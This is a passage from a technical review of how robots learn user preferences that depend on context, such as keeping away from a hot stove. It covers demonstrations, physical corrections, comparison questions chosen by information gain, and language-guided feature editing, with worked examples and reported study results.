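Studies of handovers and care show that people have preferences and notice when a robot follows them, but reveal little about how widely those preferences vary. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) had 14 people teach a robot arm how they wanted it to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon. The study compared teaching methods and does not report how much their preferences differed. *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025) found that people differ in how they pull an object from a robot's grip, but that they can change their behaviour over repeated handovers, so a difference seen on the first attempt may not last.

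*Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (Canal, Torras and Alenyà, 2021) tested care tasks with 30 healthy adults aged 20 to 39. Before a robot fed them with an empty spoon, put a shoe on them and helped them into a jacket, participants chose settings such as its speed and how much it should talk. The robot did each task twice. In two of the three tasks, one run followed the participant's choices and the other deliberately departed from them. In the remaining task, neither run followed them. Participants correctly identified what had happened 72% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers.

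The choices made a noticeable difference, but the paper does not report how many people picked each setting. The success rate could have been just as high if all 30 participants had asked for a slow robot. Some choices were also not strictly preferences. For the shoe and the jacket, participants stated how far they could move a foot or an arm, and they were allowed to pretend to have an injury.

### How to measure the differences

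To compare people, researchers have to show everyone the same situations, because otherwise an effect of context can look like a difference between people. A review of robot navigation, *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, describes an experiment in which seated people wanted the robot to stop closer than walking people did. *SensHRPS* (2025) adds that taller and more human-like robots often have to keep a greater distance. The procedure matters too. According to *The anisotropy of personal space*, studies of how close people let one another come have produced averages from about 35 cm to more than 120 cm. In the stove example, a good set of situations would include a cold, a warm and a very hot stove, each with several distances and more than one utensil, so that all four kinds of difference can appear.

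Researchers also need to ask each person some of the questions more than once, because people don't always answer the same question the same way, and this inconsistency can look like a difference in preferences between people. Suppose everyone prefers path B beside a hot stove but picks it only 90% of the time. Two answers then match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, whether they come from the same person or from two different people. If one person in five preferred path A just as consistently, agreement within each person would stay at 82%, but agreement between people would drop to about 62%, and that gap would be evidence that their preferences differ.

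Distances allow a finer breakdown. Each measurement is a sum of four parts:

distance = average for this context + personal offset + personal reaction to this context + noise

The personal offset is how much further away someone wants the robot in general than others do. The personal reaction is how much more or less than others that person responds to, say, a hot stove. This reaction matters most for context-dependent preferences, but measuring each person once per context cannot separate it from noise. *Don't stand so close to me*, a study of the distance people keep from one another, is a good model. Each participant went through eight conditions four times, in a random order within each block of trials. Averaging four measurements halves the noise. The random order helps because people often accept a smaller distance from a robot as they get used to it, and some change their preferences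 while teaching.

Two reviewers should independently code every written answer for direction, threshold, strength and relevant context, marking any that is missing as "not stated" so that a vague answer doesn't count as agreement. Fashae and colleagues first coded what participants wrote without fixed categories, then matched the codes to the four principles they had proposed and kept the codes that didn't fit. Between 21% and 32% of the responses contained considerations outside these principles, including appearance and other people in the home, which the study would have missed if it had used only prepared categories.

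The reviewers can then use kappa to measure their agreement. Suppose each judges that 7 of the 12 stove answers state no threshold, and they agree on 10 of the 12. Observed agreement is 83%, but they would agree on about 51% by chance, so kappa is about 0.66. They should discuss the two disputed answers or, better, ask the participants what they meant.

The sample also has to be much larger than 12. To estimate within 10 percentage points what percentage of people share a preference, researchers would need about 100 participants, and more to compare groups such as older and younger users.

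## Learning from demonstrations and physical corrections

People rarely say what distance a robot should keep from things, but every movement they show it includes one. Someone who moves the robot's hand past a hot stove shows how far away it should stay, how high it should pass and how fast it should go, without having to give numbers. People can demonstrate a whole movement or correct one that the robot has proposed or begun.

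### What each kind of movement reveals

When a person guides a robot's arm by hand, the motors usually support only the arm's own weight, so that it feels light. The robot records a complete trajectory, but only for one situation. A demonstration beside a hot stove, for example, doesn't show what the person would have done if the stove were cold, so the robot needs another demonstration. Guiding an arm with many joints is also awkward because, as Jain and colleagues point out, the person has to set the posture of the whole arm at every moment as well as the position of the hand.

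Someone who operates the robot remotely can keep their hands away from the stove. They can also let the robot work alone and take over only when they dislike what it is doing, so the timing of their intervention is also evidence of what they prefer. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote operation supervised a simulated robot in three tasks. They tended to intervene when its progress stalled, which has little to do with context. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, so a robot should not copy each one exactly. People in the *MILE* (2025) user study intervened about 30% to 40% of the time. The robot can treat the absence of intervention as weak approval, although people may sometimes not have been paying attention.

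A person who adjusts a proposed trajectory gives the robot two trajectories for the same context, its own and a better one. The difference between them suggests what the person wanted to change. Adjusting a trajectory takes less skill than demonstrating one, because the person only has to see how the proposal could be better.

### Coactive learning

Between 2013 and 2016, Jain and colleagues built an early method for context-driven preferences on such small improvements. It is a form of coactive learning, in which the robot and the user take turns:

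1. The robot receives a task and a description of the surroundings. It generates a set of possible trajectories and ranks them with its current weights.
2. The user watches the top-ranked trajectory in a simulator and either accepts it or supplies a slightly better one.
3. The robot adjusts its weights and starts the next round.

In step 2, the user can pick a better trajectory from the ranked list on a touch screen. They can also move a waypoint (a point the trajectory passes through) by guiding the arm by hand, or by dragging the waypoint on a screen if the arm doesn't allow this.

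The weights then move by the difference in features between the improved trajectory ȳ and the proposed trajectory y, both in the context x:

new w = old w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)

The program represents context by giving each object yes-or-no labels for properties such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic. A laptop, for example, is fragile and electronic. At each waypoint, the program considers only objects that are close to the carried object or beneath it. For each of these, it measures the distance to the carried object in three directions and notes whether one is directly below the other. Each pairing of a property of the carried object with a property of the other object has its own weights for these four values, so six properties give 36 pairings and 144 weights. Another 75 features cover things such as the arm's posture and how much the carried object tilts or shakes.

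Because the weights belong to object properties, what the robot learns about a knife also applies to scissors. But each label has only two values, such as hot or not hot, so the method cannot learn a rule like "the hotter the stove, the further away to stay" unless an engineer replaces the label with a temperature. Jain and colleagues also assumed that the robot already had labels for every object's properties.

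### One update with a knife

Suppose the robot carries a knife past a seated person, and the designers have added a label for people. This simplified example has only two features: the shortest distance between a sharp object and a person, and the length of the path, both in metres. At first the robot only minimizes path length. It proposes a path that passes 0.2 metres from the person, and the user moves a waypoint so that the knife stays 0.6 metres away.

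| | Distance from sharp object to person | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| Improved path | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Proposed path | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Difference | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Weight at the start | 0 | −1.0 |
| Weight after one correction | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| Weight after the same correction again | 0.8 | −0.4 |

After one correction, the proposed path scores 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 1.0 = −0.62 and the improved path scores −0.67, so the robot would still pass too close. After the second correction, the scores are −0.24 and −0.04, so the robot takes the wider path. If it carries a spoon instead, the first feature is zero on both paths, and the robot takes the shorter one. The user has taught the robot a preference that depends on what it carries, without mentioning sharpness.

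The corrections also lowered the penalty for each metre of path from 1.0 to 0.4, which the user may not have intended. The penalty fell only because the detour happened to be longer, but the robot would now accept longer detours for any reason, even with a spoon. The weights don't specify a distance that is far enough, so the robot would choose still wider paths as long as each extra metre of distance adds less than two metres of length. The user might then have to correct it in the other direction.

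Coactive learning has a mathematical guarantee that holds even when users' corrections are imperfect. On average, each correction only has to close some fraction α of the gap in score between the robot's proposal and the best possible trajectory. The average gap over T rounds is then at most proportional to 1 / (α√T). A user whose corrections close half as much of the gap may therefore need four times as many rounds to reach the same average. The guarantee assumes that the features can express what the user wants, and it is weaker when corrections are consistently wrong in one direction.

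### Household and checkout tests

Jain and colleagues tested the method on 35 household tasks and 16 grocery checkout tasks. The tasks included moving eggs, carrying water near a laptop and handling a knife near a person. Experts rated 3,400 trajectories from 1 to 5. The main measure is the rating of a method's top-ranked trajectory divided by the highest rating available, so a perfect choice scores 1.

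| Method | Checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Coactive learning, average over 20 rounds of feedback | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Preferences coded by hand | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Planner that ignores preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |

At the checkout, the hand-coded preferences did worst in tasks that involved people, scoring 0.33 against 0.90 for coactive learning. In household tasks that involved people, the hand-coded preferences scored 0.40 and coactive learning scored 0.78. Training on similar tasks improved the robot's initial performance on a new task, but the improvement was smaller when both the carried object and the surroundings were new.

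The user study was much smaller. Seven undergraduates who had no part in the research taught their own preferences in ten tasks. Five of the students used a checkout robot and two used a household robot. The two household users already knew the robot's software, so they were not typical non-experts. On average, a user chose from the ranked list three times and moved waypoints twice per task, which took 5.5 minutes on the checkout robot.

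The checkout users rated the trajectories they had trained 3.8 out of 5 on average, and those trained by others 3.6. Two of the five users rated the others' trajectories higher than their own. So the users could train acceptable behaviour quickly, but the study gives little evidence that the behaviour was tailored to each user.

### Path and speed, taught separately

*An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning* (Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues, 2023), from Delft University of Technology, uses almost the same update, but with a full demonstration in place of a small improvement. It multiplies the difference in features by a learning rate between 0 and 1, so one demonstration need not change the weights by the full amount. The features are the height above the table, the distance to an obstacle, the side on which the robot passes it, and the speed, which can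 differ near and far from the obstacle. Height and distance lose their influence at extreme values, which roughly represents the idea of "far enough".

The method learns and plans the path first, then the speed. When a robot optimises both at once, they interfere with each other. For example, a preference for high speed can make the robot choose a longer path. Teaching them separately is also easier for the user, who does not have to get the shape and timing of a movement right in the same demonstration.

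Fourteen people aged 23 to 36, six of whom had used robot arms before, taught the robot to carry tomatoes around an obstacle, starting with their own preferences. Each participant guided the arm along a path, then moved it along a straight line to show the speed they wanted. Most chose a constant medium speed, but at least one wanted the robot to slow down near the obstacle and at least one wanted it to speed up there. The written answers about the stove showed no such clearly opposite preferences.

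The researchers then changed the start, goal and obstacle positions. Most participants were satisfied with the new trajectories without demonstrating again, and on average they interacted with the robot for 16.5 seconds before they were satisfied. One participant had a strict height preference that the method failed to capture, and needed three rounds in the first scenario. Participants could demonstrate their preferred speed only once and could not correct it afterwards. Most wanted the same speed throughout, so the study barely tested speed preferences that depend on the surroundings.

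In a second experiment, the same people taught the robot three assigned preferences: pass the obstacle on the robot's side, stay far from it and keep high above the table. They then rated the robot's trajectory and two decoys, each of which broke one of these preferences. They rated the robot's trajectory clearly higher, and it was closer to their demonstrations. It deviated from them by an average of 0.14 to 0.20 of the distance from start to goal, compared with 0.23 to 0.39 for the decoys.

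The robot had only the positions of the start, the goal and the obstacle. If the obstacle had been a stove, the robot could have learned a preferred distance from it, but not that the distance should depend on how hot the stove was. Avaei and colleagues suggest adding properties such as sharpness, but expect a richer description of the context to require more demonstrations.

### When the robot lacks the right feature

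If none of a robot's features represents what the user cares about, more teaching can make the robot worse. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) tested an existing method with 500 simulated users, who each gave one demonstration followed by ten comparisons. When the robot lacked one of the three relevant features, its performance fell as users answered more comparisons, because it interpreted the answers as information about the two features it had. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes that the robot estimate how well its features explain each correction and learn little from those they explain badly. This prevents some of the damage but doesn't identify what was wrong.

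Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions*, let the robot add the missing feature. When the user steps in because the robot has done something unwanted, the robot learns a feature that describes the failure in terms a person can understand, then uses it to adjust its behaviour. They tested this on household tasks with 48 participants, each of whom experienced only one version of the robot. The robot that added features performed better than one that added none, and participants gave it better ratings for workload, usability and trust. The comparison does not show how often the robot correctly identified a person's reason for stepping in.

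*Towards Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (Hedlund-Botti, Moorman and colleagues, 2024), an earlier plan for the method, describes how a robot might work out why someone interrupted it. In its example, a robot points a knife at a person, who presses a button to stop it. A program uses the movements of the robot and the objects, and the time of the interruption, to predict that the knife's orientation was wrong. The program treats two people who interrupt in the same situation as having the same reason, but if there is also a hot stove nearby, one might object to the heat and the other to the knife.

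The plan also uses the moment of interruption to estimate what distance that person considers safe. This works only if people react promptly. In a pilot with 13 participants, many did not interrupt until the robot had failed beyond repair, for example by sweeping all the glass onto the floor. If the hand approaches at 25 centimetres per second, even a 0.8-second delay makes the robot record a distance 20 centimetres too short. The researchers planned to add a warning button that people could press without stopping the robot.

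### Feedback while working together

All of these methods require people to stop what they are doing and teach. *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (Candon, 2026), a Yale University dissertation, describes a robot that also learns from what people do for their own part of a shared task. The robot brings ingredients for a pizza and the person assembles it. If the person puts on the cheese before the sauce, the robot can infer that it should bring the cheese first next time. The person can also press a button to mark the robot's last action as acceptable or unacceptable.

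The method separates the goal from the preference, with a number γ (gamma) that sets their relative importance:

reward = goal reward + γ × preference reward

The person and the robot both know the recipe, so adding pepperoni to a pepperoni pizza reveals little about the person's preferences. The order in which they add ingredients reveals more. The robot learns eight weights, six for the order of ingredients and two for how many may lie on the shared workspace. It assumes the person prefers each action they take to the others available at that moment. When the person presses "unacceptable", the robot learns only that something else would have been better.

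In 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, the average error in the weights was 0.15 when the robot used both the person's actions and the buttons, 0.24 with the actions alone and 0.25 with the buttons alone. But the simulated users pressed a button after every action, always without error. The results followed a similar trend in a laboratory test with 21 people.

Real feedback can also fade. In another of Candon's studies, 72 people played a video game with a small robot that sometimes crossed to their side of the screen to help. Their faces moved less during these visits in the last two games than in the third and fourth. A robot that treated a blank face as approval could become more confident just because the person had got used to it.

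The pizza method assumes that people want the robot to follow the same preferences they follow themselves. This makes sense for the order of ingredients, but it may fail near a stove. A cook who often reaches over a hot pan might still want the robot to stay well away from it, but the robot would learn to reach over it from watching the cook.

### One correction, several possible causes

Suppose a robot is carrying a knife over a hot stove and the user pushes its hand 30 centimetres to the side. The user may have objected to the heat, to the knife or to the route, perhaps because they never want the hand above that part of the kitchen. The push looks the same in each case. It also lengthens the path and changes the arm's posture, and the robot could mistake either effect for what the user wanted.

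In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the robot treats a push during a movement as evidence about what the user wants and adjusts the rest of that movement. To limit unintended learning, it updates only the feature that best matches the correction. In the knife example above, it would raise the weight for distance to 0.8 after two corrections and leave the penalty for length at 1.0. The improved path would then score −0.82 and the proposed one −0.84, so the robot would still switch to the improved path, without becoming more tolerant of detours in general. Hedlund-Botti and colleagues note that learning one feature per correction improved both performance and users' ratings in an earlier study. But the rule cannot separate causes that always occur together. For example, the heat, the knife and the route explain a single push beside the stove equally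 well.

The robot can separate them by repeating the same path with one circumstance changed at a time:

| What the user objects to | Knife, cold stove | Spoon, hot stove | Spoon, cold stove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Accepts | Corrects | Accepts |
| The knife | Corrects | Accepts | Accepts |
| The route | Corrects | Corrects | Corrects |
| Only a knife over a hot stove | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
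| Either heat or the knife | Corrects | Corrects | Accepts |

Every row has a different pattern, so three further examples are enough if the user responds consistently. If each response has an 80% chance of matching the user's preference, all three match only about half the time, so the robot has to repeat the examples. It also has to record the passes that the user accepts, because a robot that learned only from corrections would miss most of the information in the table.

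A user who objects to a robot's route could be objecting to any object along it, so the route may need further tests. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, keep the robot's movement fixed and let the user rearrange a virtual scene until the movement becomes acceptable. If moving a laptop out of the way is enough, the arm's posture cannot have been the problem. In one test, a cup stood next to a laptop and only the laptop mattered. None of the models learned this from corrections to the robot's path, but one did from examples in which the laptop was moved.

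In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The researchers gave it equal numbers of examples with open and closed cups, and any path was fine when the cup was closed. Two of the models then learned almost perfectly to ignore the laptop when the cup was closed. The researchers made all the examples themselves, so it is still unknown whether users would think of moving the right object.

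People are unlikely to provide the other examples on their own. Someone who objects to the heat has no reason to react when the robot passes over a cold stove, and the pilot study with late interruptions shows that people may also stay silent when something is wrong. The robot could set up the missing situations and ask the user to respond to each one. It could also ask the user for a reason, or name the feature it is unsure about before requesting another demonstration, as the robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) does.

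## Learning from comparisons and rankings of behaviour

A robot can show the user two trajectories for the same task and ask which is better, instead of waiting for a correction. The user only has to judge what they see, which takes no skill at guiding an arm. But each answer reveals little. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, points out that a robot may need many more comparisons than demonstrations, which is impractical for non-expert users. Much of the research is therefore about choosing the questions well.

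### How a choice changes the weights

The robot assigns a probability to each set of weights the user might have. After every answer, it uses the Bradley-Terry model to calculate the chance that a user with each set of weights would have given that answer, and multiplies that set's probability by this chance. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose the stove is hot and the robot doesn't know how much the user minds waiting. The stove feature has a weight of 1, and the robot considers three penalties per second equally likely: 0.1 (patient), 0.2 (moderate) and 0.5 (hurried). As before, path A passes close to the stove, takes 5 seconds and has a stove value of 0.1, while path B stays away, takes 8 seconds and has a stove value of 0.9. With β set to 10, a patient user would pick B 99% of the time, a moderate user 88% and a hurried user 0.1%. If the user picks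 B, the probabilities that the user is patient, moderate or hurried become 53%, 47% and less than 0.1%. If the user picks A, they become 0.6%, 10.6% and 88.8%.

### Choosing the next question

The most common way to pick a question is by its expected information gain:

expected gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the weights)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) interpret the first term as the robot's uncertainty about what the user will say, and the second as the user's uncertainty when answering. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the user finds easy to give.

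We can compare some questions by adding three more paths beside the hot stove. Path C is a long detour with a stove value of 1.0 that takes 11 seconds. Path D is as close to the stove as A but as slow as B. The third is nearly identical to A, with a stove value of 0.13 and a time of 5.1 seconds. The percentages below are the chances that each user picks the second path in a question.

| Question | Patient | Moderate | Hurried | Expected gain |
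|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 99% | 88% | 0.1% | 0.76 bits |
| A or C? | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.73 bits |
| A or its near-copy? | 55% | 52% | 45% | 0.005 bits |
| D or B? | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.97% | 0 bits |

The robot can't predict whether the user will prefer A or its near-copy, but the user can hardly tell them apart, so the answer is close to random. "D or B?" is very easy to answer, but all three users would choose B. The robot learns the most from asking "A or B?" because the answer depends on who the user is. Once the user has picked B, repeating the question would gain only 0.05 bits of information, while asking "A or C?" would gain 0.72 bits because it separates the patient user from the moderate one.

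An older method, volume removal, chooses questions only to eliminate as many candidate weightings as possible. Bıyık and colleagues proved that comparing two identical trajectories is an optimal question under this method, although the answer provides no information. In their example, a robot learning how fast to move asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Bıyık later reported in an overview that choosing questions by information gain made learning about ten times as data-efficient as the methods of the time.

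The robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops when no remaining question is expected to provide enough information to outweigh its penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the robot in the example would go on to ask about A and C but never repeat the question about A and B.

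Information gain depends on the belief the robot starts with. If a user demonstrates the task first but gives little attention to one feature, the robot may become confident in the wrong weight for it and waste its early questions correcting the mistake. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) correct the belief before the questions begin. Their robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards what it learned about underspecified ones, and assumes irrelevant features have weights near zero. The most informative questions are then those about the underspecified features. In simulations with a robot arm, starting from the corrected belief beat the usual starting point by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

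### Ranking several trajectories

A user can also rank three or more trajectories. The usual model, called the Plackett-Luce model, treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the user picks the best trajectory, then the best of those left. For the patient user above, path B scores 0.1, C scores −0.1 and A scores −0.4. The chance of picking B first is 88%, and the chance of then preferring C to A is 95%, so the user gives the order B, C, A about 83% of the time.

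Three trajectories can be ranked in six ways, so a ranking can provide up to 2.6 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two. But the user has to watch and remember three trajectories instead of two.

### Changing the surroundings as well as the movement

In the example, the robot learns about the user's patience only because the stove is hot. Beside a cold stove, all three users would almost always pick the faster path A, and the robot would gain only 0.02 bits from the same question. A robot that asks all its questions in one kitchen while nobody is cooking could therefore learn very little about stoves, no matter how well it chooses the paths.

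Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, let the robot redesign the scene in simulation before it asks. The method has two nested searches:

1. An outer search proposes changes to the scene, such as moving the objects on a table or replacing the asphalt on a road with grass.
2. For each scene, an inner search draws several very different sets of weights from the robot's current belief and plans the best trajectory for each. It then finds the pair of trajectories with the highest expected information gain.

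The robot shows the user the best pair of trajectories from the best scene. Each trajectory is the best for somebody, so the options represent preferences a person might really have.

The user study had 25 participants from a university campus, aged 20 to 39, who answered six questions per task. Participants taught assigned preferences, which were to keep a robot arm from passing over electronics on a table and to keep a delivery robot off asphalt. Because these preferences were assigned, Tung and colleagues could compare the learned reward function with the correct one. They tested CRED against a method that showed random movements in randomly altered scenes, and one that kept the scene fixed and varied its current best guess.

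| Median result | CRED | Random movements and scenes | Fixed scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the correct reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the correct reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED's advantage in accuracy was statistically significant except against the random method on the table task. Participants also reported less mental effort with CRED. The random method's movements didn't have to reach the goal, so they were varied but hard to interpret.

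In simulation, the method with the fixed scene stopped improving at about 60% accuracy, because its questions could cover only features in that scene. CRED also learned more slowly or less accurately without its search for scenes.

CRED still assumes that each feature has the same weight in every scene. Its changes to the scene determine whether a path crosses asphalt, but not whether asphalt matters more in the rain. To learn how heat changes a preference, the robot would need to vary the heat in its questions and have a reward function that can represent the effect.

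### Whether people can see the robot improve

A robot can appear to be learning nothing when it asks the most informative questions. Once it has a good estimate of the weights, the most informative trajectories are those that it scores as equally good, and these are often mediocre. In simulations with eight features by Dennler and colleagues, the options chosen by information gain did not improve over 30 rounds, averaging about 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, even though the robot's estimate was improving.

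One alternative, an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, draws trajectories at random from around its current best guess and, after each ranking, moves that guess towards those the user preferred. The proposals improve but become so similar that people struggle to rank them. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, combine the two ideas in a method called CMA-ES-IG. It draws many trajectories in the same way, sorts them into as many clusters as there are options to show, and presents the centre of each cluster. The options get better over time but remain easy to tell apart.

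Dennler and colleagues compared the three methods in their handover study with 14 university students aged 19 to 32. The students ranked three movements at a time to teach their own preferences to the robot arm and to a small tabletop robot that expressed happiness, sadness and anger. They used each method for about five minutes with each robot.

| Average rating | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
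|---|---|---|---|
| Robot visibly adapts (0 to 8) | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Ease of use (0 to 8) | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Overall rank (0 worst, 2 best) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

Participants clearly preferred CMA-ES-IG overall. They found it significantly easier to use than CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than information gain, which suggests that ease depends mainly on how different the options are. The 2024 and 2025 papers report the same 14 people and the same ratings, so they count as one study.

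The study measured how teaching felt to people, not how well the robots learned. In simulations with four features, the same number as the arm had, information gain estimated the weights slightly more accurately than CMA-ES-IG. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG was clearly more accurate. People may therefore have preferred a method that learned their wishes slightly less well. That method could still be a good choice if it keeps people teaching for longer, but the study did not measure whether it does.

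*User Perception of Teachable Robots* (Tarakli and Di Nuovo, 2023) gives weak support to the idea that comparisons hide progress. In this online study, 138 people watched videos of a robot that learned in one of three ways. Compared with viewers who saw the robot download a program, those who saw an experimenter reward and criticise its actions found it significantly more responsive, but those who saw the experimenter teach it by comparisons did not. However, the viewers did not teach the robot themselves, and the difference between the two teaching methods was not significant.

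### Learning from what people try out

Comparisons can only teach weights for features that the robot already has. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) derive the features from what people explore out of curiosity. They had 25 people design signals for a small wheeled robot that looks for lost items, for example to show that it is searching or has found something. Each signal combined a video, a sound and a head movement. Participants could choose their favourite from three options, or browse up to a hundred at a time and try any of them on the robot.

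The method treats the options a person tried as interesting to them and the rest as ignored. It then trains a neural network on groups of three options, two from one set and one from the other. The network learns to give similar feature values to the two from the same set and a different value to the third. A person who tries several barking sounds and ignores the chimes teaches the network that the difference between barks and chimes matters, without labelling anything.

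Participants took an average of 9 seconds to try an option and 27 seconds to choose among three. They each tried about 73 options but answered only about 15 questions. Another 42 people then ranked signals. Features trained with the first group's browsing data predicted the second group's rankings of videos and sounds better than features learned from the signals alone. For head movements, they did no better than features from a network with random settings, which is discouraging for using the method with a robot's arm.

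Browsing works best while a robot is new to people, because those who already know what they like have less reason to explore. Browsing also reveals only the distinctions that the available options contain. If every clip of a kitchen robot showed a cold stove, people could watch all of them without teaching the robot anything about heat.

### Revising rules that users have drawn

The comparisons so far help a robot that knows little about the user's preferences. An earlier study, *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020), used comparisons to revise preferences that people had already stated. Thirty-one people drew traffic rules for a transport robot, such as roads, zones to avoid and speed limits, on the map of a simulated factory. They drew 21 rules on average. Twenty-four of them belonged to an engineering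 faculty, and ten had used the system before.

The robot then asked up to 20 questions. Each question showed the robot's current best path and an alternative that might break some of the rules, with the duration of each path and the rules it broke. The method measured the importance of a rule in seconds. For example, a user who accepts a path through a zone to save 12 seconds must value avoiding that zone at 12 seconds or less. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, the method does not allow for mistaken answers, and four people gave answers that no set of weights could explain.

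All but one participant accepted at least one alternative, and overall they chose the alternative in 44% of the questions. Before the questions, trips took 1.81 times as long with the rules as without any. Afterwards, they took 1.55 times as long. The slowdown also varied less between users, with the standard deviation falling from 0.43 to 0.22.

The questions probably revealed preferences that participants actually held. People who draw a zone on a map can't easily foresee the detours it will cause, and almost half the participants wanted to change their rules once they saw the results. They also rejected more than half the alternatives, so they were not simply agreeing with the robot. Those who had used the system before drew initial rules that slowed the robot less, and their revisions saved less time, as one would expect if the questions mainly help people see the consequences of their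 rules.

But the design also pushed everyone's rules in the same direction. The robot started by treating every rule as strict, so the answers could only relax the rules. It favoured questions in which the alternative path would save the most time, and it showed the times on the screen. Some participants complained that they had to choose between two paths that both contained something they didn't want. The rules became more alike only in their effect on travel time, so two users whose rules had similar effects might still want the robot to avoid entirely different places.

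A fairer test would start half the users with strict rules and the other half with none. If the questions uncover preferences that people already have, both groups should end up with similar rules. If the groups' rules still differ, the starting point has shaped the result. Repeating some questions a week later with the times hidden would also help.

The revised rules still had no conditions. Someone who lets the robot cross a pedestrian area to save time may be thinking of a quiet afternoon, but the robot would also apply that answer during a shift change.

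### What a choice between whole movements mixes together

When a user picks the close path beside a warm stove, the reason could be impatience or a belief that a warm stove isn't dangerous. The first concerns the weight of time and the second the effect of context on the stove feature. Suppose that the stove values of A and B differ by 0.8 when the stove is very hot, and by some fraction of that when it is warm. Two quite different users can then answer in the same way:

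| | Penalty per second | Fraction when warm | Picks A, warm stove | Picks A, very hot stove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient user | 0.3 | 0.75 | 95% | 73% |
| User unconcerned by warmth | 0.2 | 0.375 | 95% | 12% |

The robot cannot tell these two people apart by asking about A and B beside the warm stove, however many times it asks. It can do so by repeating the question beside a very hot stove, which is another reason to vary the surroundings. But if the robot also carries a knife past a person, the user's answer depends on two more unknowns, the weight of distance to the person and the effect of sharpness on that weight. The robot then has to vary the heat and the sharpness separately, and each question still gets only one answer about the whole movement.

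The robot could show two paths that take equally long and differ only in their distance from the stove, so that impatience couldn't explain the user's choice. Such pairs are hard to find because moving the hand away from the stove usually changes the length of the path and its distance from everything else. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues avoid the problem by naming a single feature and asking only about that.

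## Learning from verbal corrections and reasons

A user can also tell the robot in words what was wrong with a movement. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), which introduces a method called FLEX, uses "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" as its main example. If the user only guided the arm around the laptop, the curve could also mean that they want the arm close to the person at the other end of the table. The verbal correction removes this ambiguity because it identifies the laptop as the object that matters and a possible spill as the reason. It doesn't specify how far from the laptop the arm should stay.

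Words can also express things that a push can't. Ngui and colleagues point out that nobody can communicate a preference about an object's attributes just by moving the robot. FLEX therefore uses language to learn which features matter, and demonstrations to learn how much they matter. A correction is easier to interpret than a statement made before seeing any behaviour, because the correction refers to a particular movement.

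### How FLEX edits the features

The robot performs the best trajectory it can find with its current features and weights, and the user types a correction. The language model GPT-4o then edits the list of features in three steps. Suppose the list contains the distance to the goal and the distance to a wooden bowl:

1. Add: The model judges whether the existing features cover the correction. They don't, so it proposes one new feature, the distance to the laptop, and writes the code to measure it.
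2. Generalise: The model states the intent behind the correction, such as protecting electronics from liquid. It then checks each feature against this intent and widens "distance to the laptop" to "distance to electronic objects".
3. Mask: The model goes through the features one by one and drops those that the robot doesn't need, in this case the distance to the bowl.

The robot then learns new weights from demonstrations. Because the steps come in this order, the model can widen a new feature immediately and evaluate every feature in its final form.

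Generalising depends on a description of the scene that lists each object's properties. In the tests, the laptop was "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic". The test kitchen labels the stove as a heat source but doesn't record whether it is on, so a robot corrected with "Don't burn yourself on the stove" would avoid a cold stove too. The distance features also don't depend on what the robot is carrying. A robot that had learned to keep coffee away from electronics would keep a dry sponge away from them too, until another correction led the model to drop the feature.

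### Results in simulation

In the first test, a simulated robot crossed a small grid while avoiding hot appliances or dangerous ground. Each of the seven starting lists needed different edits. A score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 the worst.

| Edits needed | FLEX | One combined request | Add only | Remove only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
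| Mask | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Generalise and mask | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

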